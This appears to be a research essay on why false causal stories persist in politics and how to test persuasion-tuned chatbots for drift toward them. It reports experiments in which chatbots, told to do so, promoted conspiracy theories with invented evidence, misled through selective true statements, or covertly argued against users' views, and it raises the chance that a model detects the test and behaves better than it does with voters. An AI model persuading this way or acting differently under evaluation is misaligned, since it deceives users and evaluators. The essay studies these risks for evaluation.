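When the complex group has governed for a long time, the simple group has seen crime fall by 1.41 with 0.71 units of policing. Because it thinks the social programmes do nothing, it concludes that each unit of policing cuts crime by 2. It now expects its own policy to cut crime by 2, and it thinks the government is wasting money, perhaps on favours to special interests.

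In the model, people vote when they think enough is at stake to justify the effort, so power goes to the group that sees the bigger gap between its own policy and its rival's. Levy and colleagues prove that this is always the group that expects more from its own policy. The simple group expects its policy to cut crime by 2 and the complex group expects 1.41, so the simple group wins. But it cuts crime by only 1, so it starts to lower its estimate of what policing can do. Once that estimate drops below 1.41, the complex group cares more about winning and returns to power. Its success then raises the simple group's estimate of policing again.

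In the long run, the simple group's estimate stays close to 1.41 and the group governs about 41 per cent of the time. The average cut in crime is about 1.24 instead of 1.41. If social programmes were three times as effective as policing, the simple group would govern only 24 per cent of the time, but it would overestimate policing's effectiveness by a factor of more than three. A group with a worse account therefore governs less often but adopts more extreme policies when it does.

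Bad luck speeds up these changes of power, because a poor result hurts confidence in the governing group's policy more than in its rival's. In simulations where luck hardly affected the outcome, 53 per cent of the simple group's losses of power coincided with a bad shock. Where luck dominated, nearly all did, and each spell in power lasted much longer.

Levy and colleagues point to American attitudes to crime as an example. Public support for being tough on crime and the growth of imprisonment both fell from 1950 to 1970, rose until the mid-1990s and then fell until 2010. The model could produce swings like these, but the figures don't show that voters were misreading the success of broader policies.

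The cycle also depends on the simple group's members never considering a new cause, whatever the data show. If they allowed for an unknown background level of crime, that term could absorb their error and the cycle would stop, unless budgets also varied from year to year.

This theory makes it less reassuring to score a persuasion-tuned model on confidence instead of mobilisation. Nobody in the theory likes policing for its own sake, yet after a long run of good government the expected payoff is 2 under the false account and 1.41 under the true one. A developer who then trained a model on how much people expected from a policy would reward it for promoting the false account.

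### Why a better explanation may fail to spread

People sometimes revise their causal models, but the accounts that fit the facts best may still not take over. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) shows why. In its model, each generation fits its beliefs to the previous generation's results and acts on those beliefs, and beliefs gain followers when their holders earn more.

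One of their examples is about income tax. Workers choose low, medium or high effort, which brings in an average income of 3, 4 or 5 respectively. The tax takes a sixth of income up to about 5.3 and eleven-twelfths of anything above that. Workers who mistake it for a flat share of income choose high effort, which is worth about 2.60 to them after tax and the cost of the effort, although medium effort would be worth about 2.80.

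Now a few workers realise that the rate might rise with income, which fits the data better. But the data all come from people earning around 5, close to the point where the rate jumps. These workers assume that the tax rises that steeply everywhere and choose low effort, which is worth about 2.50. They end up worse off than the people who believe in a flat tax, so their better explanation dies out.

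A partial correction can therefore leave people worse off than the original mistake did. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest this may help explain why astronomers kept the Earth-centred model of the heavens for over a thousand years. The refined model had two core assumptions, and dropping only one of them brought no improvement.

People who try a new idea and fail can still produce evidence that helps others find the truth. Doctors who prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness caused a catastrophe, but the damage revealed that the drug blocks the growth of blood vessels, and it later became a successful treatment for the blood cancer myeloma. This kind of discovery is less likely in a closed group whose members all want the same thing, because they all act alike. It cannot happen if a false account correctly predicts everything people see and nobody tries the alternative.

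This pressure towards better beliefs is weak in politics because a voter gains almost nothing from understanding inflation, whereas a worker can earn more by understanding the tax schedule.

Self-doubt does not necessarily stop people's behaviour from cycling either. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* models a person who fears that the truth is not among the explanations she is considering, and who worries less when one of them has fitted recent events well, and her behaviour still moves in cycles.

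### Discrediting critics in advance

These theories assume that people trust the record. People can notice a failing public service for themselves, but they learn about corruption or inequality mostly from journalists and officials, and a politician can attack those sources.

Szeidl and Szucs (2024), in *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, describe a false story that protects a politician from future bad news. In this story, the intellectual elite, including the news media, conspires to call her incompetent because it dislikes her ideology. Szeidl and Szucs draw their examples from the United States, Hungary and Israel.

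In one model, journalists report honestly because none of them could influence an election alone. A bad politician expects criticism, so she spreads a conspiracy story to give voters another explanation for it. A good politician doesn't need the story because she expects praise. Some voters are receptive, meaning the story makes them think a conspiracy is more likely.

Suppose that half of all politicians are good and that honest journalists judge them correctly 80 per cent of the time. A voter who reads criticism of a politician, and has never heard the politician's conspiracy story, lowers her estimate of the chance that he is good from 50 to about 20 per cent. A receptive voter who has heard the story might put the chance of a conspiracy at 80 per cent. She would then put the chance that the politician is good at 40 per cent, because without a conspiracy only a bad politician would tell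 such a story.

Criticism now raises that figure to about 42 per cent, since conspirators always criticise and honest journalists only usually do. Praise would lower it to zero, because only honest journalists would offer it. The press can no longer hurt the politician's standing with this voter, and she may even gain by provoking it. Szeidl and Szucs argue that such a politician will reject policies that experts support, even when she knows they work.

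More credible evidence may not help either. If voters stop believing that individual journalists would lie, the politician can switch to a story about an organised conspiracy, which can explain away stronger evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Szeidl and Szucs (2022) also model media outlets that repeat the false story because distrust of other journalists brings them an audience. A chatbot tuned for engagement could benefit in the same way.

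As evidence, Szeidl and Szucs note that Donald Trump's support among Republicans rose in 2023 while prosecutors were bringing four criminal cases against him. They also find that scandals involving Republican candidates for the House increased donations from Republicans who supported Trump. Both facts fit the theory, though loyal supporters might give more support to a politician in trouble without believing in any conspiracy. Szeidl and Szucs acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that politicians' stories created the false beliefs they describe.

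### Chatbots arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the truth has an advantage in conversation. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. In three of the experiments, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

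| Chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with an accuracy rule | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy rule, the truth had no consistent advantage on average, although a separate check rated 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments false. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations.

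Large changes in belief, which the averages obscure, were more common among people who heard the true side. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The case for the theory more often persuaded people that it might be true, while the case against it more often persuaded them to give it up.

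Corrections also worked. After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging, but participants heard the correction within minutes, along with an admission of possible deception that voters rarely get from a campaign. Participants also hadn't been told beforehand that the people correcting them would be part of the plot, which is what the politician in Szeidl and Szucs's model tells voters.

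Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually did not comply when Costello and colleagues told it to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. In these conversations, 3.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's claims were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude, 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini.

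In the last experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. Conversations promoting a theory had much less effect on sharing. Claude and Grok each raised the sharing of supportive posts by about 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no clear effect. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

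Here too, which side training favours could depend on the choice of score. In the first two experiments, people rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, so tuning on users' ratings would favour the false side, while tuning on what they said they would share would favour the true side. Real sharing may favour the true side less, since tweets that assigned blame got many more retweets in Bilotta and colleagues' data.

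### Whether a rule of accuracy would stop a false causal story

The accuracy rule required GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When the model was promoting a theory, the rule cut the proportion of false claims from 23 to 6 per cent and the effect on belief by almost two-thirds. It made little difference when the model was arguing against a theory.

Part of the reduction came from the conversations, about 15 per cent of the total, in which GPT-4o did not promote the theory at all. In many of them it began to lay out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Where it did argue for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64 per cent of what it was without the rule.

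Costello and colleagues attribute what remained to *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot can pick out facts that look suspicious and omit the context, or place two true claims side by side so that the listener draws a false conclusion. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points, close to the average for all promoting conversations.

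These results probably overstate how well the rule would work against a story like coalition D's, in which inequality falls whenever C is out of power. Most of the conspiracy theories were factually false, so a model that kept to accurate claims had few arguments for them or ended up arguing against them. A model could argue for D's story without stating any false facts, so the rule would not hinder it.

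The experiment can't measure how large this difference is, because none of the theories was a false causal claim resting entirely on accurate figures. It included only people who were unsure, with ratings between 25 and 75. The researchers also tested the rule in a separate experiment, whose participants were about eleven years younger on average than those who had talked with standard GPT-4o, although age did not predict how much people's ratings changed. The chatbots were following instructions to mislead and had not been trained on the responses they got.

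Other research suggests that models can easily slant a true record. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language model versions six invented facts to treat as true, three in favour of a decision and three against. The models then wrote a summary, either as neutral advisers or for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. When given a goal, they rarely dropped the unfavourable facts, but all 12 moved the favourable ones nearer the beginning and described the evidence in more flattering terms. The study measured only the texts, so it doesn't show how much the slant changed readers' minds.

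Models that are free to lie have little need to mislead people without stating falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI and human persuaders tried to talk people into wrong answers. The AI made false statements in 51 per cent of its conversations and misleading ones in 37 per cent, but only 1.4 per cent of all conversations, with AI or human persuaders, contained misleading statements and no false ones. The odds of persuading someone were still about 1.6 times as high in conversations with misleading statements, and training that penalised only false statements would leave models able to use them.

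Correcting a number may not remove the story around it either. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models stopped producing the inflated number of arrests but still produced the claim that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording had this effect even when the posts always gave the number as 24.

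A rule that also covered conclusions could use a category from *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages. The category is for messages that encourage a causal conclusion the evidence doesn't support, even if their statements are accurate. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model can judge conclusions when the theory is famous. GPT-5.2's training data probably included many rebuttals of the moon-landing hoax, but it will have included far fewer of a new claim about why prices rose last year.

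### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

A chatbot might also spread a false account slowly, by slipping it into everyday conversations. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

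Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points, while the covert chatbot shifted it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities. This rarity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people the message reached. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

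Velez and colleagues did not find that opinion moved further each week or that people who heard more small nudges moved more, as would be expected if the nudges added up. The effect was larger among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey. This may mean that each nudge faded quickly, but the researchers did not assign those openings at random.

This is good evidence against one kind of slow drift, in which a hidden instruction shifts people's opinions slightly every week until the total change is large. It is weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives slanted answers when people ask it why something happened. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test closer to that case. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to be positive for half of them. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three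 weeks later. Such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, which Velez and colleagues cite, put politics, public policy and social issues at about 6 per cent of American conversations with Claude.

The covert chatbot was also following a cautious instruction, and nobody had tuned it to persuade. A more forceful chatbot might be more persuasive, but users would be more likely to notice what it was doing. Users found even the cautious version slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other users during the study. A company that tuned its chatbot on user satisfaction would therefore have some reason to avoid open political argument, at least with users who disagreed.

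People who already hold a firm view may react differently from the undecided. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but that attempts to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. If so, a chatbot could weaken someone's belief in a true account more easily than it could strengthen it. That person would then be unsure, like the people whom Costello and colleagues' chatbots moved in both directions.

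A chatbot that tried to restore a true account by mentioning it in passing would also face the obstacles that Velez and colleagues found. The large shifts away from conspiracy theories came from conversations in which people had agreed to discuss the theory itself, and a voter who is content with a false narrative has little reason to start such a conversation.

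## How to test a model for drift toward false causal stories

If voters can't be relied on to drop a false narrative, an evaluator would want to find it in a model's output before voters read it. The experiments on tuned models counted invented figures, populist phrases and manipulative tactics, so a test for false causes needs its own measure. The basic design is to give the same prompts to the model before and after tuning, identify the causes given in each text for the outcome, and compare how often they are wrong.

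### Issues and prompts

The test needs issues whose causes are well established. An evaluator can ask several experts to independently draw a causal graph for each issue, and drop the issue if their graphs conflict. The American inflation of 2021–22 would be a poor choice. Among the economists in Andre and colleagues' survey who mentioned supply or demand, 77 per cent mentioned both, so a text that blames only one is incomplete but hard to call false.

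She can also invent a country and write its record, like the twenty years of governments in the wealth-tax example. Because she built the data, she knows the true cause and can change the record or the number of parties. But an invented country has no familiar culprits and looks more like a test, so it is safer to use real issues as well. Some should be issues on which the public has no firm opinion, because readers' attitudes moved more on such topics in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*.

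The prompts should include some that ask for arguments for the policy that works, or that let the language model choose what to argue for. In the benchmark model, anyone arguing for a policy that doesn't work needs a false narrative. If every prompt asked for such an argument, nearly all the texts might contain false narratives before tuning, and tuning could hardly raise the share. If a reward model picks the drafts that users see, the evaluator should test those drafts.

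The evaluator can tune a third version of the model on randomly chosen texts as a control, which El and Zou's experiment lacked. Running the untuned model more than once also helps, because its results can vary between runs. El and Zou measured the share of misleading sales pitches three times for each model, and for untuned Qwen the standard deviation between runs was about a fifth of the average.

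### From a text to a label

For each text, a labeller records the outcome it discusses, the policy it supports and the causes it gives for the outcome. The labeller chooses the causes from a fixed list: the policy, each group's presence in or absence from government, outside forces, and anything else. These records form a small graph, which simple rules turn into a label. The examples below assume that clinics work only when taxes pay for them.

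| Label | Causes in the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| True | The policy that matters, with or without who governs | "The clinics work when taxes pay for them." |
| Denial | Outside forces only, or a statement that policy makes no difference | "Clinics are failing everywhere, whatever governments do." |
| Exclusionary | A group's absence from power, and no policy | "The clinics were fine until that party got in." |
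| Other | Anything else, such as the wrong policy | "The clinics work when we cut red tape." |

A text that names both the policy and the party counts as true. In Eliaz and colleagues' model, knowing who governs doesn't help people predict the outcome once they know the policy, so a narrative that lists both leads to the right beliefs. If there are only two parties, "Things go well when we govern" counts as an exclusionary narrative, because it is equivalent to saying things go well when the other party is out of power. With more parties, it belongs under "other".

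Denial is the hardest label to apply. Eliaz and colleagues define it as an empty list of causes, but a text that never discusses causes isn't a denial. It should go under "other", marked as making no causal claim. Otherwise a change in how often the model discusses causes could look like a change in which causes it gives. Suppose 50 per cent of texts make a causal claim before tuning and 65 per cent do afterwards, and a fifth of those claims are exclusionary both times. The exclusionary share of all texts rises from 10 to 13 per cent, although the mix of causal claims is the same.

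A separate fact-checker should score the accuracy of the figures in each text without seeing the text's label. The evaluator can then count the texts that combine accurate figures with a false cause. Penalizing a model for invented facts might make such texts more common.

### How well existing tools read causes

Human coders are the most reliable option. Andre and colleagues had research assistants, who did not know the study's aims, turn people's written explanations of inflation into graphs. Two assistants coded each answer separately, and someone reviewed every conflict. When one coder recorded a factor, the other also recorded it 88 per cent of the time. When one recorded a link between two particular factors, the other did so 77 per cent of the time. They agreed 94 per cent of the time on whether an answer mentioned any demand-side factor.

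However, their categories would need changing for this test. "Government mismanagement" covers both complaints about failed policies, which may be true narratives, and statements that Joe Biden and the Democrats are at fault, which look like exclusionary ones.

Small trained models can help separate text that makes causal claims from text that doesn't. García-Corral (2025), in *Identifying attributions of causality in political text*, trained one on headlines about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. It found 86 per cent of the headlines that made a causal claim and correctly rejected 79 per cent of the others. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time when marking which words gave the cause and which gave the effect. But it looks for causes and effects stated within a single sentence, so it could miss the causal claim implied by "Inequality fell for six years. Coalition C was out of power."

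Large language models can read across sentences, but they make other mistakes. Schmidt, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Economic Narratives in Large Text Corpora*, asked GPT-4o to extract causal claims from 80 newspaper excerpts about inflation. Its accuracy was 44 per cent against a list that three experts had agreed on, while the experts' own first attempts scored between 67 and 74 per cent. GPT-4o also reported at least one narrative in each of the four excerpts that contained none. The coding instructions excluded claims that one thing does *not* cause another, which would remove many denial narratives.

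In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o short stories built from sentences on the web and asked whether, according to the story, one event caused another. It was right 91 per cent of the time when the story agreed with what the model had learned about the world, and 52 per cent of the time when the two conflicted. GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones probably do better, but the weakness matters here because false narratives on well-understood issues also conflict with what a model has learned. A labeller that simply answers questions about a text would therefore do worst on these narratives, which are the most important ones to label correctly.

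Accuracy on the conflicting stories rose to 93 per cent when GPT-4o first drew the whole causal graph and Yamin and colleagues read the answer from it. In their experiments with invented stories, the gain disappeared when they gave the graph back to the model along with the story. An evaluator should therefore have the language model draw the graph and use an ordinary program to apply the labelling rules. A fixed list of causes should also help. Yamin and colleagues told the model which events to connect, but Schmidt and colleagues' model had to find the events itself. This difference may explain much of the gap between 93 and 44 per cent.

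### How many texts the test needs

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in exclusionary narratives from 10 to 13 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number of texts she needs from each version of the model is

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. With 0.10 and 0.13, this gives about 1,770 texts per version. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent would need only about 200.

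The formula treats every text as independent, but 44 texts about the same issue will tend to resemble one another. Adding issues therefore helps more than adding texts on each issue. To estimate the margin of error, the evaluator can repeatedly draw whole issues at random from her sample and recalculate the result each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method with scientific papers in place of issues.

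### What labelling errors do to the result

A labeller's *sensitivity* is the share of real cases it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of other texts it correctly clears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how the observed share depends on both:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

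true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a labeller correctly flags 85 per cent of exclusionary narratives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other texts, its results need correcting for both kinds of error. If it flags 10 per cent of texts before tuning and 13 per cent after, the true shares are 0.05/0.80, or 6.25 per cent, and 0.08/0.80, or 10 per cent. The real rise is therefore 3.75 points instead of 3. With 1,770 texts per version, the margin of error puts the rise between about 1.1 and 6.4 points, even if the two error rates are known exactly.

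Labelling errors also increase the number of texts needed. If the *true* shares were 10 and 13 per cent, this labeller would report 13 and 15.4 per cent. Detecting that smaller gap would require about 3,320 texts per version.

A bigger danger is that the labeller may make different errors on the two versions. Suppose the true share is 6.25 per cent both before and after tuning, but the tuned model writes in a more heated style that lowers the labeller's specificity from 95 to 92 per cent. The labeller would then report 10 per cent before tuning and 12.8 per cent after, and the whole increase would be due to labelling error.

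Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a marker's error rates can differ in practice between the models it marks. He used language models to mark two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one marker scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. He recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model.

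That takes a lot of hand labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* checked GPT-5.4's judgements of whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar against 164 pairs with known answers. The model had a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent. But the specificity figure is based on only 94 pairs, so it is uncertain by roughly 3.6 points either way, which is more than the 3-point fall in the example above. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a fall, an evaluator would need to hand-label about 1,060 texts without an exclusionary narrative from each version. That is more than half of her 1,770 texts, so she might as well label them all by hand.

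Automatic labelling is more useful for detecting large changes than small ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing a limited number of hand labels to minimize the margin of error. When false narratives are rare, most of the labelling effort should usually go to measuring specificity, because even a low rate of false alarms can produce as many hits as the real cases do.

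A labeller that misses many false narratives can also make a model look safe. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault in customer-service conversations and reported no faults in one set of conversations. A result of zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate. Evaluators can guard against this by mixing in false narratives of their own and counting how many the labeller finds.

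### Comparisons that separate the explanations

A real rise in false narratives could have causes other than the one the economists' theory proposes. The audience might like a combative style, or further training might have made the model more error-prone. Comparing several tuned versions can help tell these explanations apart. The predictions below apply to a model that is free to choose its policy, coalition and narrative, and that its developer tunes on mobilisation.

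| Comparison | What the equilibrium model predicts | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real or simulated audience | Similar drift if both have the same tastes and judge stories by the same record; more false narratives after a run of good policy than after a run of bad | The simulated audience rewards false narratives equally whatever record it sees |
| Strong or weak KL penalty | With a weak penalty, the mix ends up closer to the equilibrium shares, so a mostly truthful model tells the truth less often | The mix does not change, or moves away from those shares |
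| Training once or retraining on new outcomes | A model trained once after good years keeps its false narrative; a retrained one returns to the truth more often as failures enter the record | False narratives stay equally common after repeated failures |
| Few or many politically distinct groups | More blame and less denial as simple divisions multiply; less harm to policy if people accept any combination of groups as a scapegoat | Blame is equally common however many groups there are |

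The second row, which adds the formula for a KL penalty to the economists' model, also implies that an AI model that starts out less truthful than the equilibrium mix should become *more* truthful when the penalty is weak. That change would be hard to explain by style alone.

The choice of simulated audience affected El and Zou's disinformation results more than their populism results. They suggest this is because false claims may appeal to particular world views and experiences, which the life stories in their first experiment included and the demographic profiles in the second did not. But the voters had no public record to consult, so the experiment could not test the prediction in the first row.

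The last row also has a more exact version. Eliaz and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that exclusionary narratives appear only if storytellers can blame some group that opposes the good policy and whose own propensity for the bad policy is smaller than

F(N,b) − F(N,g)

which is the whole society's propensity for the bad policy minus its propensity for the good one. In the security example this is 6 − 3 = 3. Each faction of the Left has a propensity of 1 for the dovish policy, so the Centre can afford to lose either of them. If every possible scapegoat were too valuable to exclude, denial would be the only false narrative. An evaluator with an invented country could make the scapegoats larger or smaller and see whether the tuned model switches between blame and denial at about the predicted point. A model that had merely learned to sound angry would have no reason to switch there.

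### How the test can go wrong

If the causes of an issue are contested, human coders will disagree about the labels, and language models' labels will probably be less reliable too. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks. The models' labels differed from the humans' mainly on texts where the humans disagreed with each other, and the annotators' demographic group mattered much less. The evaluator should therefore repeat her comparison using only issues on which the coders agreed. If the rise disappears, it may have reflected the labellers' opinions rather than a change in the model.

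A labeller can mistake rhetoric for a causal claim. If it counts attacks like the one about an assault on the Constitution as exclusionary, false narratives will seem to become more common whenever tuning makes a model more aggressive. This apparent increase will shrink if the labeller has to quote both the outcome and its supposed cause. Running the labeller on insults that contain no causal claims would show how often it makes this mistake.

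Labellers can also treat parties differently. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used language models to label comments on German parties' TikTok videos. In the labels from all four versions of the labeller, anti-immigrant comments were more common under videos of the centre-right CDU/CSU than under those of the far-right AfD, but labels from human crowd workers did not show this. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), positive coverage of Donald Trump moved a news article's ideology label to the right by 0.32 and 0.26 with two models not trained for the task, compared with about 0.14 with human experts.

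*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that average accuracy can conceal such patterns when language models are used as labellers. A simple check is to swap the party names in a sample of texts and label them again. The label should stay the same if the swap leaves the logic of the story unchanged. In texts about real issues, the swap can make a true statement about who governed false, so the check works best with invented parties.

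Finally, the model may detect the test and give more careful explanations than it gives to voters. An evaluator with access to a campaign's records can check for this by comparing the model's answers to test prompts with its answers to real users on the same issues. She can also reuse voters' own messages as prompts. Without the records, she can only make her prompts look as ordinary as possible, and a low rate of false narratives would be weaker evidence that the model is safe to use.
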